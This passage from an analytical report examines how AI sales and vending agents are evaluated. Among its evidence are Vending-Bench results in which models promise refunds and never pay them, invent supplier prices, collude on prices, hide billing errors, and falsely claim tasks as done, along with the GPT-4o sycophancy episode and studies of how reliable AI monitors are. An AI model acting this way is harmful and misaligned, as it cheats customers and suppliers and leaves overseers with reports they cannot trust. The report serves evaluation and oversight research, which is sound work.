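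Customers can be misled without finding out, even after they use the product. In one of the paper's examples, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two of the three machines had them, at $770 and $950, but an assistant trained with hindsight said that only the $950 machine did. The customer bought it. Hindsight would confirm that the racks were adjustable, so the service would look good even though the customer had overpaid by $180. People who buy nothing receive no new information. In another version of the training, the evaluator learned the facts about every option, which brought satisfaction and benefit closer together. A simulation can easily provide that information, but a real shop seldom tells customers that they could have paid less. Anyone who compared the assistant's answer with the product list would immediately see that it had left out the $770 machine.

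Liang and colleagues define benefit entirely from the customer's point of view, so their measure misses harm that falls only on others. If an assistant invents a defect in a rival's dishwasher and the customer is happy with the one it recommends instead, the rival's lost sale does not lower the assistant's score. Simulating another ten years of the customer's life would not change this. The researchers would have to think of the rival's interests in advance and add them to the measure.

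A company may also have little reason to use this kind of training. When none of the televisions had 8K resolution, the assistant trained with hindsight told the customer, which is good for the customer but may lose the shop a sale. Liang and colleagues changed whose benefit the training rewards as well as when that benefit is measured. If a company delayed the feedback by a year but used its own revenue as the reward, training could still favour designs like StubHub's hidden fees, which raised spending without any sign that buyers stayed away.

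## AI agents running a simulated shop for profit

Andon Labs, an AI safety company in San Francisco, has had most of the leading models run a simulated vending business, with instructions to make as much money as possible and no training for the task. It keeps the agents' accounts, emails, notes and reasoning logs, so its researchers can judge each run by both its profit and how the agent earned it.

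### A year with a vending machine

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs one vending machine for a simulated year, starting with $500. It finds wholesalers on the internet, orders stock by email, fills the machine, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee. The run ends early if the agent misses the fee more than ten days in a row. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

The agent is scored on its bank balance at the end of the year. It is instructed to "maximize profits and your bank account balance over the course of one year" and told that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance". Unrealized profits don't count, so stock left unsold on the last day adds nothing to the score.

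*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes an earlier version of the test, in which the main difficulty was staying on task. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average net worth of $2,218, against $844 for the one person who tried the test. But in its shortest run, it wrongly treated the business as failed, tried to close it, and then tried to contact the FBI over the continuing $2 fees. Newer models rarely break down like this. Andon Labs has also made the test more realistic by adding customers who ask for refunds and wholesalers who overcharge, switch the goods or go out of business.

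In a multi-player version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade and send money, but Andon Labs scores each one separately.

### What a refused refund costs the agent

In a real shop, a customer who can't get a refund for a bad snack may stop buying there. If the simulator models this, an agent that refuses refunds will lose sales later in the year and finish with a lower balance. Otherwise, refusing refunds has no delayed cost in the test.

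Backlund and Petersson explain how the original simulator calculates each day's sales of a product. In outline:

sales = base sales × price effect × weekday × month × weather × variety

The effect of price on sales depends on how far the price is from a reference price and how sensitive buyers are to the difference. If the reference price is $2.00 and each 1% increase cuts sales by 1.2%, a price of $2.50 is 25% higher and cuts sales by 30%. The program then adds random noise, rounds the result and limits it to the stock in the machine. None of these steps involves complaints, refunds or reputation.

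Andon Labs describes Vending-Bench 2 in similar terms, giving weekday, season, weather and price as examples of what affects sales. It mentions refunds only as costly demands from unhappy customers. Nothing in these descriptions suggests that refusing a refund lowers later demand, though the simulator could contain a penalty that Andon Labs hasn't described. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, reasoned that ignoring refund emails saved money and had no clear penalty.

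If the published description is complete, an agent that refuses a $3 refund ends the year with $3 more. The simulation doesn't count the customer's loss, and running it longer would only let the savings accumulate.

Adding reputation to the simulator would solve only part of the problem, because the agent knows when the year ends. Suppose a refund costs r, and a customer who gets one brings in a profit of m each week that the shop would otherwise lose. With w weeks left, the refund pays for itself if

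m × w > r

If a refund costs $3 and paying it earns the shop an extra $0.25 a week, the shop needs 12 weeks to recover the money. In a 52-week run, an agent that cared only about its final balance would pay refunds for the first 40 weeks and refuse them for the last 12. This is an end-of-period effect, in which good behaviour that depends on future rewards tends to stop when the end is near. Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, reportedly skipped one refund because too little time remained for its reputation to matter. If the simulator doesn't model reputation, Fable 5 had misunderstood the rules and could have refused refunds from the first day.

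The effect doesn't appear everywhere that theory predicts it. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, studied emails between competing agents in the Arena and expected misconduct to increase towards the end of the year. Instead, the odds that an email was deceptive or otherwise improper fell by about 10% every 30 days, or roughly three-quarters over the year. The agents may have tested each other early on and settled into a routine, but the researchers can't rule out other explanations. Refunds may follow a different pattern, since these emails went to competitors.

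### Refunds from one model to the next

In the best-known refund case, a customer asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a refund on an expired Snickers bar. The model agreed but never sent the money, because "every dollar matters", according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. In its review of the year, the model listed "Refund Avoidance" as a strategy that had saved hundreds of dollars, the website Claude World reports.

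A reviewer who read only the emails to customers could have missed this, since the model had politely agreed to pay. To catch it, the reviewer would also have to check whether any money left the account.

Andon Labs found that the next version, Opus 4.7, received hundreds of refund requests for faulty items and paid none, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refunded every customer. Opus 4.7 earned more than GPT-5.5 when each ran a machine alone ($10,937 against $7,524), but GPT-5.5 earned more when they competed in the Arena.

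Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no lying about refunds or other deception by Opus 4.8, a later Anthropic model. Opus 4.8 made much less money than Opus 4.7, but the reasons Andon Labs gives have little to do with honesty. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, often left its machine mostly empty and charged too much for drinks. In one run it paid more than $9,000 for an overpriced "membership". The larger problem was that Opus 4.8 was easy to cheat, but a manager who saw only the two models' balances might conclude that honesty had reduced its profit.

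Fable 5 partly regressed. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes the model reasoning that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway".

By the end, Opus 5 was reportedly approving about 10% of refund requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol was approving 71%. TechRepublic puts Opus 5's refunds at $8.54 and GPT-5.6 Sol's at $655. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol finished slightly ahead in the Arena, with about $7,400 against $7,000, according to TechFeed. Running alone, Opus 5 earned more on average ($11,182 against $9,619), but its results varied so much between runs that the difference could easily be chance.

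Andon Labs reportedly put the gain from refusing refunds at no more than about $424 a run. That is under 4% of Opus 5's average balance when it ran alone, and about 6% of its average in the Arena. Better stock control or a cheaper wholesaler could easily add more profit. The gain is also hard to detect in the balances. If the ±$2,094 that Andon Labs gives beside Opus 5's average is the standard deviation between runs, reliably detecting a $424 difference would take about 380 runs with refunds and 380 without. Andon Labs normally does five or six runs. A company that ran a larger test would learn only that refusing refunds increases profit.

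### When thinking about a refund costs money

Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School worked with Andon Labs to study 20 commercially available models, including Opus 4.6, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek v3.2. According to Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble*, the agents started with $500 and a few snacks and drinks. They paid the usual $2 a day plus a fee for every token (a word or piece of a word) they processed, so deliberating longer reduced their profit.

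Some agents refused refunds by telling customers that a defect was normal variation in the product. Others cited company policies that didn't exist, and some colluded with competitors. Nobody had told the agents to break rules, or told them not to. Soltes said the misconduct "was not an accident" and that the agents did it to raise profits.

Li and colleagues, who worked with the same kind of records, describe the study as a collection of qualitative examples that doesn't measure how often each kind of misconduct occurred.

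The reasoning logs also show that agents considered refund requests carefully at first but later dismissed most of them outright, often without reading them properly. Soltes explains that the agents came to treat thinking about a refund as a burden in itself.

An agent can save money by ignoring complaints. Suppose it spends 10 cents considering each complaint and grants a $3 refund in one case out of twenty. Each complaint then costs an average of 25 cents, 10 for considering it and 15 for refunds, and ignoring all complaints saves the full amount. Even if the agent would have refused nearly every request, it would still save the 10 cents spent considering each one.

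This makes the logs harder to use as evidence. Early in the year, they show the agent weighing the customer's claim against the money. Months later, they may show only an unanswered email, with no reasoning to suggest that the agent did anything wrong. A reviewer who samples only recent logs could mistake a settled habit of ignoring customers for an oversight.

Soltes suggests the simplest rule might be to hold managers responsible for the agents they oversee. But he points out that much of the saving from using an agent disappears if a person has to approve every decision.

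### Invented prices

Refunds are small, but stock is one of a vending business's main costs, and an agent can lower that cost by lying to wholesalers. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) reported that all three models lied to wholesalers. Each model ran a machine alone six times, and they competed in four Arena games. Opus 5 had joined or proposed price-fixing in all six of its Arena games. None of the new models colluded, and Opus 5.5 considered and rejected price-fixing about thirty times.

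Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text available to the model at that moment, or if the model's reasoning showed that it had made the number up on purpose.

In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying a wholesaler $1.35 for a soda and asked to pay $1.00, but the wholesaler refused. Opus 5.5 then told another wholesaler that it was currently paying $1.00, and that wholesaler matched the price. In a different run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and claimed that a previous distributor had charged those lower prices for months, although it had dealt with that distributor for about three weeks.

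The agent's first lie to a wholesaler, about a competing offer, saved 35 cents a can. On the bank statement, the saving looks the same as one from honest bargaining or from finding a cheaper supplier. The wholesaler has no reason to complain because it doesn't know the competing offer was false. Somebody has to compare the email with the earlier invoices to find the lie.

GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. It also kept goods suppliers had failed to charge for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. xAI's Grok 4.7 lied to suppliers and competitors. When a supplier sent the same shipment twice, Grok hid the mistake and recorded doing so as a policy in its notes. Opus 5.5 still refused customers refunds, and Grok 4.7 refused most of the refund requests it received.

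### Profit and honesty side by side

The table ranks nine models by their average balance when running alone. The last column covers conduct in solo runs and in the Arena.

| Model | Final balance | Conduct toward customers and suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied, according to Andon Labs |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented supplier bids, ignored most refund requests |
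| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Invented quotes, paid no refunds |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers, refused most refunds |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | Approved about 71% of refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Lied to suppliers, promised a refund and didn't pay |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices, refunded every customer |

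GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 were among the models with the best records for honesty, but GPT-6 Astra made the most profit and GPT-5.5 the least. A company that chose GPT-6 Astra for its profits would also have got an honest agent, but only by luck, because choosing by profit a few months earlier would have led it to Opus 5 or Opus 4.7, which were less honest.

Li and colleagues tested this more systematically with 12 models. They ranked the models by the profit each made when running alone and compared that ranking with how often each sent improper emails to competitors in the Arena. The correlation was practically zero (−0.07), but 12 models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

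Dishonesty can still increase profit, as the invented soda price clearly did. But other differences between the models, such as how well they keep the machine stocked, affect the balance much more and hide the gains from lying. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer simulation of vending at several sites, starts from a similar observation, that final results alone reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. It cites other simulated shops that attribute gains and losses to particular actions. Doing the same for Opus 5.5 could show that part of its margin on soda came from one email, but an analyst would still have to read the email to learn that the price in it was false.

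Public comparisons are seldom this detailed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has a *Vending-Bench 2* page that takes its results from Andon Labs' leaderboard and lists one headline score per model, averaged over five runs.

### What reading 2,583 emails found

Andon Labs' posts quote striking examples, so it is hard to tell how typical they are. Li and colleagues provide the best available count, but it covers only messages between competing agents. They analysed 2,583 emails from 20 Arena runs with 13 models and classified an email as misaligned if it contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to collude.

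Their method has three stages:

1. A language model reads the email and assigns it to a category, without knowing which models sent and received it.
2. Another step extracts factual claims, such as "I paid you yesterday", and ordinary software checks them against the simulator's records.
3. A language model reads a summary of the sender's reasoning just before it sent the email, looking for an intention to mislead.

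The researchers classified 12.6% of emails as misaligned. Every run contained at least one misaligned email, as did about three-quarters of the individual agents' years. Rates for individual models ranged from 3.5% to 38.1%, though some models sent very few emails. With two other language models as judges, the overall rates were 11.5% and 10.4%.

About 65% of the misaligned emails made false factual claims. The researchers had reasoning summaries for 131 of these emails, and none of the summaries showed a clear intention to deceive. Many of the false claims were about payments, which the agents could have looked up. In 73% of those cases, the agent had viewed its own account within the previous simulated day. Some of the claims were probably careless mistakes, but a summary may also omit an intention to deceive. Whether or not the agent meant to deceive the competitor, comparing the email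 with the bank records was enough to find the false information.

Another 69 emails looked innocent and passed the factual checks, but the sender's reasoning showed that it knew it was misrepresenting something. A reviewer needed to check the emails, the accounts and the reasoning, because each revealed cases that the others did not.

The review still missed some misaligned emails. One of the researchers labelled 50 emails by hand, and the reported accuracy figures imply that the researcher found seven misaligned ones, of which the language model caught four. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that the true rate is higher than 12.6%.

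Li and colleagues also found that the odds of an agent sending a misaligned email were 1.65 times as high when the other agent had recently sent one, and 1.58 times as high when the sender was low on stock. The low-stock result was weaker with the other judges. If these patterns hold in real businesses, a reviewer with limited time could start with agents that are running out of stock or dealing with a dishonest partner. A low balance was a less useful signal, since falling revenue had no detectable effect, though few of the emails came with enough data to test it.

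### Does conduct in a simulation matter?

The most serious objection is that the models often detect that nobody will be hurt. Fable 5's output stated this when it skipped the payment. Most people who lie in poker or in board games about diplomacy don't cheat their customers in real life. On this view, an agent's refusal to refund a simulated customer is weak evidence of how it would treat a real one.

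This is a good reason not to take the refund rates as forecasts for real shops, but it doesn't explain all of the behaviour. Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud in the simulation even when Andon Labs tried to get it to, which would be odd if it regarded everything there as a game. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how easy a tactic is to detect rather than how much harm it would do, but warns against drawing strong conclusions from one evaluation.

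Awareness of being in a simulation can also make an agent behave better. Opus 4.8 sometimes avoided misconduct because it suspected that the simulation might penalize it. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, explained its honest conduct in terms of ethics and integrity. Both models would have clean records, but Opus 4.8 might behave differently once it was confident that nobody was checking.

Another objection is that an agent told it will be judged "solely" on its balance might reasonably infer that it should ignore everything else. Readers of Andon Labs' results have pointed out that the prompt also contained the words "do whatever it takes". Li and colleagues searched the 52 of 58 Arena instruction files they could read and found no terms related to deception or collusion, either encouraging or forbidding them. GPT-5.5 worked towards the same goal and still paid refunds, so the goal didn't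 force any model to cheat.

I think the objection is partly right, because an instruction to deal honestly might well improve some agents' behaviour, and a company should include one. But real managers often set targets without mentioning the rules. Wells Fargo's sales plans contained no instruction to fake deposits. An agent that is honest only when it is told to be is risky to use, since no manager can list every form of cheating in advance.

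The last common objection is the small number of runs. Five or six years of trading per model, and sometimes only four or five Arena games, are too few to rank models with similar scores. But an agent may decide hundreds of refund requests within a run, so a model that pays none of them has shown a consistent pattern. Those decisions aren't independent, however, because an agent can write a policy into its notes early in the year and follow it for months, as Grok 4.7 did with duplicate shipments. A refund rate based on five runs might therefore reflect only five policy decisions.

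Andon Labs designs the test, runs it and chooses which examples to publish. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson also co-wrote Li and colleagues' paper, whose reference list names him as an author of the Harvard study. The finding that agents lied is well supported, since the posts quote the messages and explain what counts as a lie. But a test by people with no connection to the company would give stronger evidence of how often agents lie and which models are worst.

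### A real shop that was too generous

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, in an experiment called Project Vend. Unlike the simulated shops, this one was real, with a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had instructions to avoid bankruptcy. It set its own prices and talked to customers over Slack.

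Claudius, the AI agent running the shop, lost money, mostly by being too generous to customers. Employees persuaded it to give them discount codes and lower prices it had already quoted, and they got some items free, including a tungsten cube. It sold other metal cubes for less than it had paid, which caused the largest drop in the shop's value. When one customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind.

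An employee asked Claudius why it gave Anthropic staff a 25% discount when they were 99% of its customers. Claudius agreed that this was a problem and announced that it would end the discounts, but it began offering them again within days.

Anthropic suspects that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it grant requests too readily. The experiment also differed from the simulation in that Claudius was an older model, its customers could argue with it, and many of them enjoyed trying to make it misbehave. So the experiment doesn't show that an agent that refuses refunds in a simulation would treat real people kindly.

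Agents can be badly mistaken about their situation. Claudius once told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When the customers pointed out that it couldn't, it tried to contact Anthropic's security staff. An agent that can make this mistake might also mistake a real customer for a simulated one, so a company can't rely on an agent to cheat only simulated customers.

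Andon Labs has continued to run real machines. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven of them, with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in total sales, and lists scamming customers among the kinds of misbehaviour that staff look for. Real sales figures alone would be no more useful than simulated ones for detecting such scams.

Anthropic could see Project Vend's losses in the accounts because every free item and every cube sold below cost reduced the shop's value. If Claudius had kept the money for items that never arrived, the same accounts would have improved, at least until somebody complained. Anthropic suggested that future agents might learn from rewards for sound business decisions and penalties for selling metal cubes at a loss. A reward based only on the bank balance would discourage giving away cubes, but it would also discourage paying refunds.

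## What outcome checks catch and what needs reading

A company that judges an agent by later results has to be able to measure them, and late losses are usually much harder to measure than early gains. For 80% power and a 5% significance threshold, the number of people needed in each group is, as before, roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% and 0.84 limits the chance of missing a real difference to 20%. Suppose a new agent raises conversion from 10% to 12%, but its manner puts off a few existing customers, so the share who stay for a year falls from 50% to 49.5%.

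| | Conversion | One-year retention |
|---|---|---|
| Rates | 10% and 12% | 50% and 49.5% |
| p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) | 0.196 | 0.500 |
| (p₁ − p₂)² | 0.0004 | 0.000025 |
| People needed per group | 3,800 | 157,000 |
| Time needed | 4 days, at 2,000 visitors a day | 1 year |

The retention test needs about 41 times as many people, mostly because the difference is a quarter of the size and the required sample grows with the inverse square of the difference. Waiting longer doesn't help a company that has too few customers. With 20,000 customers, the company could reliably detect only a fall in retention of about two points or more.

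A half-point loss would still matter to a company with a million customers who each pay $120 a year, because it would lose 5,000 of them and $600,000 a year in revenue. The loss could also build up from ten small changes that each add 0.05 points, and a test of any one of them would need 15.7 million customers per group.

### Changing tactics and overlapping agents

The calculation assumes that everyone in the test group gets the same treatment all year, but an AI agent may rewrite its messages every day. If the 157,000 customers in the test group are split among 365 tactics, each tactic reaches about 430 of them. Even with a comparison group of the same size for each tactic, only a tactic that cut retention by nearly ten percentage points would reliably stand out. About 18 harmless tactics would also look significant by chance.

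The company can still randomly assign customers to the agent or to no agent and compare the totals. After a year, it learns the average effect of everything the agent tried. The company may then know whether it should have used the agent, but not whether to keep the version running now.

Several agents working at once create a different problem. Suppose a new sales agent promises free returns, and a new support agent strictly applies a written policy that doesn't offer them. Customers leave only if they deal with both agents.

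| One-year retention | Old support agent | New support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Old sales agent | 50% | 50% |
| New sales agent | 50% | 44% |

Removing either new agent restores all six points, so each seems responsible for the whole loss. The company could split the blame evenly, but it can't tell from the figures whether the promise or the policy was the mistake. It also can't produce this table unless it assigned the two agents to customers separately, and with ten agents there are 1,024 combinations. Someone who reads a handful of conversations with departing customers would find the promise and the refusal.

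### Long holdout groups

A holdout group measures the total effect of all a company's changes, so it handles both problems if the company only needs the total. But holdouts need to be large. A company with a million customers that keeps 1% of them on the old version can reliably detect a fall in retention of about 1.4 percentage points. Detecting a fall of half a point would take a holdout of about 86,000 customers, or almost 9%. Facebook's ad-free group can be a much smaller share because the company has so many users.

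A holdout relies on customers noticing harm and then leaving or buying less. Like Google's post-period design, it misses harm that doesn't change what customers do, such as payments for a forgotten subscription. Customers outside the holdout are harmed while the company waits, and the company loses revenue later.

### Deferred pay and clawback

A company can also delay the seller's commission until it knows the results. In the subscription example, a commission of $10 per sale earns the seller $1,200 with the pushy script and $1,000 with the honest one. If the company pays only for subscribers who are still there after three months, the seller earns $600 with the pushy script and still earns $1,000 with the honest one. This gives the seller a reason to avoid customers who will soon cancel, though it still gets paid for those who have forgotten to cancel.

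A clawback pays the seller immediately and takes the money back if the sale turns out badly. Recovering only the bonus is a weak deterrent. For example, a banker who would earn no bonus honestly might get $250 by cheating, with a 20% chance of having to return it. Cheating would then earn the banker $200 on average, so making it unprofitable would require an additional fine of more than $1,000 each time the bonus is recovered.

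Wells Fargo's human sales staff showed how a condition on pay can fail. Some bankers met the funding requirement by moving money into the accounts themselves. Penalties for senior managers also came late, with the bank's main regulator issuing its final decision on three executives in 2025, more than eight years after the bank dropped its sales targets.

A bonus has to be deferred for as long as the harm takes to appear, and the delay exposes honest sellers to events they don't control. A careful loan officer could lose the bonus because a local factory closed and borrowers lost their jobs. A longer delay gives such events more influence on the result and makes the same bonus worth less to someone who needs the money now.

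An AI agent has no salary to withhold, but a company could defer payment to the firm that supplies the agent, or to the manager who runs it, and hope that they supervise it better. It could also delay the reward in training until the customer's outcome is known. Hindsight feedback imitates this by simulating the outcome. If real outcomes take a year, however, the company may have replaced the model before it can learn from them. All these arrangements require somebody to identify the bad sale before the final payment, and the seller pays only if it is still around and has the money.

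### Ratings and warranties

Online markets rely on ratings to punish dishonest sellers, but AI sellers can plan how to avoid that punishment. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which OpenAI's GPT-4o played every seller and buyer. Sellers knew the quality of their goods, but buyers saw only the description and the seller's ratings before paying.

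Before the sellers acted, the researchers asked them what they intended to do. In the market with ratings alone, all the sellers planned to exploit the end of the simulation, when bad ratings could no longer hurt them. Human sellers also behave worse when they are about to leave. Lei and colleagues cite a study of eBay that found a 44% rise in negative feedback before sellers left the site.

In a second version of the market, sellers could attach a warranty to an item by depositing money. A buyer who received worse goods than the seller described could pay $1 to claim the deposit, which was $8 for an item advertised as high quality.

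| What the seller does | Seller's profit per item |
|---|---|
| Sells high quality, described honestly | $4 |
| Sells low quality, described honestly | $1 |
| Sells low quality as high quality | $6 |
| Does the same under warranty, and the buyer claims | −$2 |

If buyers make a claim with probability q, a seller who cheats under warranty earns 6 − 8q dollars on average. Selling good items honestly earns $4, so cheating earns less once q exceeds 25%. Buyers have a strong reason to claim, because a deceived buyer is $4 worse off without a claim and $3 better off with one.

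Averaged over five runs, the number of low-quality items sold as high quality fell from 45.8 to 14.0. Total sales rose from 357 to about 462, and the share of fraudulent sales fell from about 13% to 3%. Sellers' profits rose by almost a third. The results varied a lot between runs, particularly without warranties, where the standard deviation was 21.5 fraudulent sales.

The researchers then tested sellers who received messages about financial trouble. With warranties, fraudulent sales averaged zero when the messages described higher platform fees and 1.0 when they described a debt crisis. Warranties helped least when the messages described a price war. Fraudulent sales then averaged 8.0, compared with 9.8 with ratings alone, and this difference was well within the variation between runs. Lei and colleagues suggest that a price war reduces the profit from honest sales, but the platform fixed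 all prices, so the sellers only received messages about a price war. Fraud was also much lower in all these tests than in the main experiment, even without warranties, perhaps because sellers could now communicate.

Warranties make a seller who lies pay for it, which is better than waiting for customers to leave. But they depend on the buyer discovering the truth and being able to prove it easily. The simulated buyers learned the true quality of every item right after buying it, whereas a real customer may never find out that a watch case isn't silicone. A customer who bought a suitable dishwasher without being told about a cheaper one has no warranty claim.

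### Paired audits

An auditor can check for bias without waiting for anyone to be harmed. Suppose an AI travel agent chooses between two equally good hotels, one paying it a 15% commission and the other 10%. The auditor submits the same request twice, swapping only the commissions the second time. If the recommendation changes with the commissions, and the test is repeated often enough to rule out chance, the commissions must be influencing the advice.

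*TourMart* (Liu, 2026) describes an earlier study by Salvi and colleagues that comes close to this design. In two experiments with 2,012 people, the researchers randomly designated a fifth of the e-books in a shop as sponsored. Sponsored books made up 61.2% of selections with an AI interface and 22.4% with ordinary search. Most participants didn't notice the steering, so complaints would not have revealed it.

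Liu's own audit keeps the traveller and the travel package the same and changes the message. One message comes from a small Qwen model with instructions to maximize commission. The other is a plain template that states the price, the commission rate and any extras. A second language model plays the traveller and rates how well the package fits, how far it trusts the message, how risky the package seems and how urgent the decision feels. A formula then decides whether the traveller accepts:

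value − price + message effect ≥ acceptance threshold

message effect = budget × (0.03 × fit + 0.015 × trust − 0.025 × risk + 0.01 × urgency)

The message effect can't exceed 5% of the budget in either direction. When a larger Qwen model played the traveller, it accepted only with the sales message in 12 of 143 pairs and only with the template in one, a net gain of 7.69 percentage points for the sales message. With Meta's Llama as the traveller, the gain was 3.50 points, from five pairs, which was not statistically significant. A larger sample of 270 pairs gave a significant gain of 2.96 points.

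Liu presents the first result as 7.7 extra commission-steered recommendations per 100 sessions, a stronger claim than the design supports. The audit compares a sales message with a bare template, so any livelier description might produce some of the gain, regardless of commission. It also takes the recommended package as given, so it can't detect when an agent picks the wrong hotel. Liu selected close decisions that a message could tip, so the rate would probably be lower among all travellers. More than half of the Qwen model's messages hedged or refused to recommend anything.

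A version of the test that swapped only the hotels' commissions would remove most of these doubts. It doesn't depend on customers noticing anything, and whoever orders the audit pays for it. But the auditor needs a copy of the agent to experiment on and has to guess which motive to vary. The test would also miss an agent that invents discounts for every hotel equally.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

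OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because its outcome tests were favourable, even though people who had read its responses were uneasy. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) in check.

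The update did well on most of OpenAI's standard tests, including tests of behaviour, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model, and some of them said this one felt "slightly off". The company launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users.

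OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, usage data and user feedback had made it clear that something was wrong. Besides flattering people, the model was validating their doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

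The company's two explanations point to different remedies. Its first account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That is a better outcome check. The second account, on 2 May, put more emphasis on reading. OpenAI said it would:

- treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good
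- give more weight to staff who talk to the model
- add tests for sycophancy
- let some volunteers try certain updates before launch.

Longer-term metrics alone might not have caught the problem. *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, The Decoder's summary of a *New York Times* investigation, reports that the ChatGPT update won its A/B tests because people came back more often. Bing treated frequent return visits as a sign that users were satisfied, but people may return to a chatbot because it always agrees with them.

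The Decoder also reports that the team responsible for the model's tone had called the update too sycophantic. OpenAI says testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. In both accounts, people who had talked to the model noticed a problem that the totals did not show. A single case can't show how reliable such impressions are, since OpenAI doesn't say how many updates felt slightly off and turned out fine.

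### What a reader can find, and how long it takes

Reading can catch misconduct that outcome checks miss because the result looks good. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) cites work by Cao and colleagues, who found that agents in simulated customer-service tasks broke procedure in 27% to 78% of the cases scored as successes. Some agents skipped a required check or made up a communication and still reached the correct final state.

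Finding a bad practice also takes far fewer cases than measuring its effect on retention. If a fraction r of conversations contains a certain lie, the number a reader must sample to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r) ≈ 3 / r

If an agent lies in one conversation in a hundred, a reader needs to check 299 randomly chosen conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one lie. If it lies in one in a thousand, the reader needs to check about 3,000. Neither check requires a control group or a year of waiting. The calculation assumes that the reader recognises the lie, which often means looking up an invoice, a policy or a payment, as with the vending agent that promised a refund and never sent it.

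Expert reading is slow. In *LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), AI agents worked through 14 linked consulting tasks for a simulated manager. One expert needed three hours to check 16 rounds, or about 11 minutes a round. At that rate, one expert would need 56 hours to read 299 conversations and 14 working weeks to read 3,000. Most sales chats are shorter than a consulting report, but a company with 100,000 conversations a month still can't have experts read them all.

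AI reviewers are much cheaper. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, the reviewer cost about one cent per dialogue, so reviewing 100,000 dialogues would cost about $1,000.

### How reliable AI reviewers are

That reviewer had the well-defined job of checking conversations in which customer-service agents had a private incentive to deny customers something they were owed, such as a refund. It received each conversation with the policy and the customer's record, and had to quote the false statement word for word. It agreed with human labels about 93% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.815 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Humans rejected about 9% of the cases it flagged. These figures are approximate because the check used only 60 dialogues.

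Longer work is somewhat harder to judge. Xu and colleagues compared their AI auditor with three experts on 155 rounds and got a kappa of 0.73. When the auditor could read the full history instead of a single step, the share of rounds it flagged rose by 2.4 to 12.6 percentage points, depending on the model under review. Some of the additional cases were omissions or false statements that came several turns after the event that prompted them. Similarly, an auditor may be able to recognise a sales agent's false promise only by checking it against a price list the agent received weeks earlier. The extra flags may not all be correct, because a longer history also gives the auditor more to misinterpret.

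An AI reviewer can agree well with people and still report a different rate of deception than another reviewer would. The monitor in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) flagged 89% of the responses that human annotators called deceptive, and the annotators agreed with 94% of its flags. But its agreement with three other AI judges was weaker, with kappa between 0.39 and 0.63, and the stricter judges would have reported less deception. A company that changes its reviewer could therefore see the measured rate fall without any change in its agents.

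AI reviewers did much worse when they had to decide whether an agent had finished a job. Advani studied 9,876 simulated customer-service cases in which a database recorded what actually happened. In airline and retail cases, almost half of all failures ended with the agent claiming success, for example by announcing a refund it never made. Advani asked five AI judges to identify these cases and scored each judge by how often it rated a false success as more suspicious than a real one. Guessing would score 50%, and no judge did better than 65%, even when given the full task requirements.

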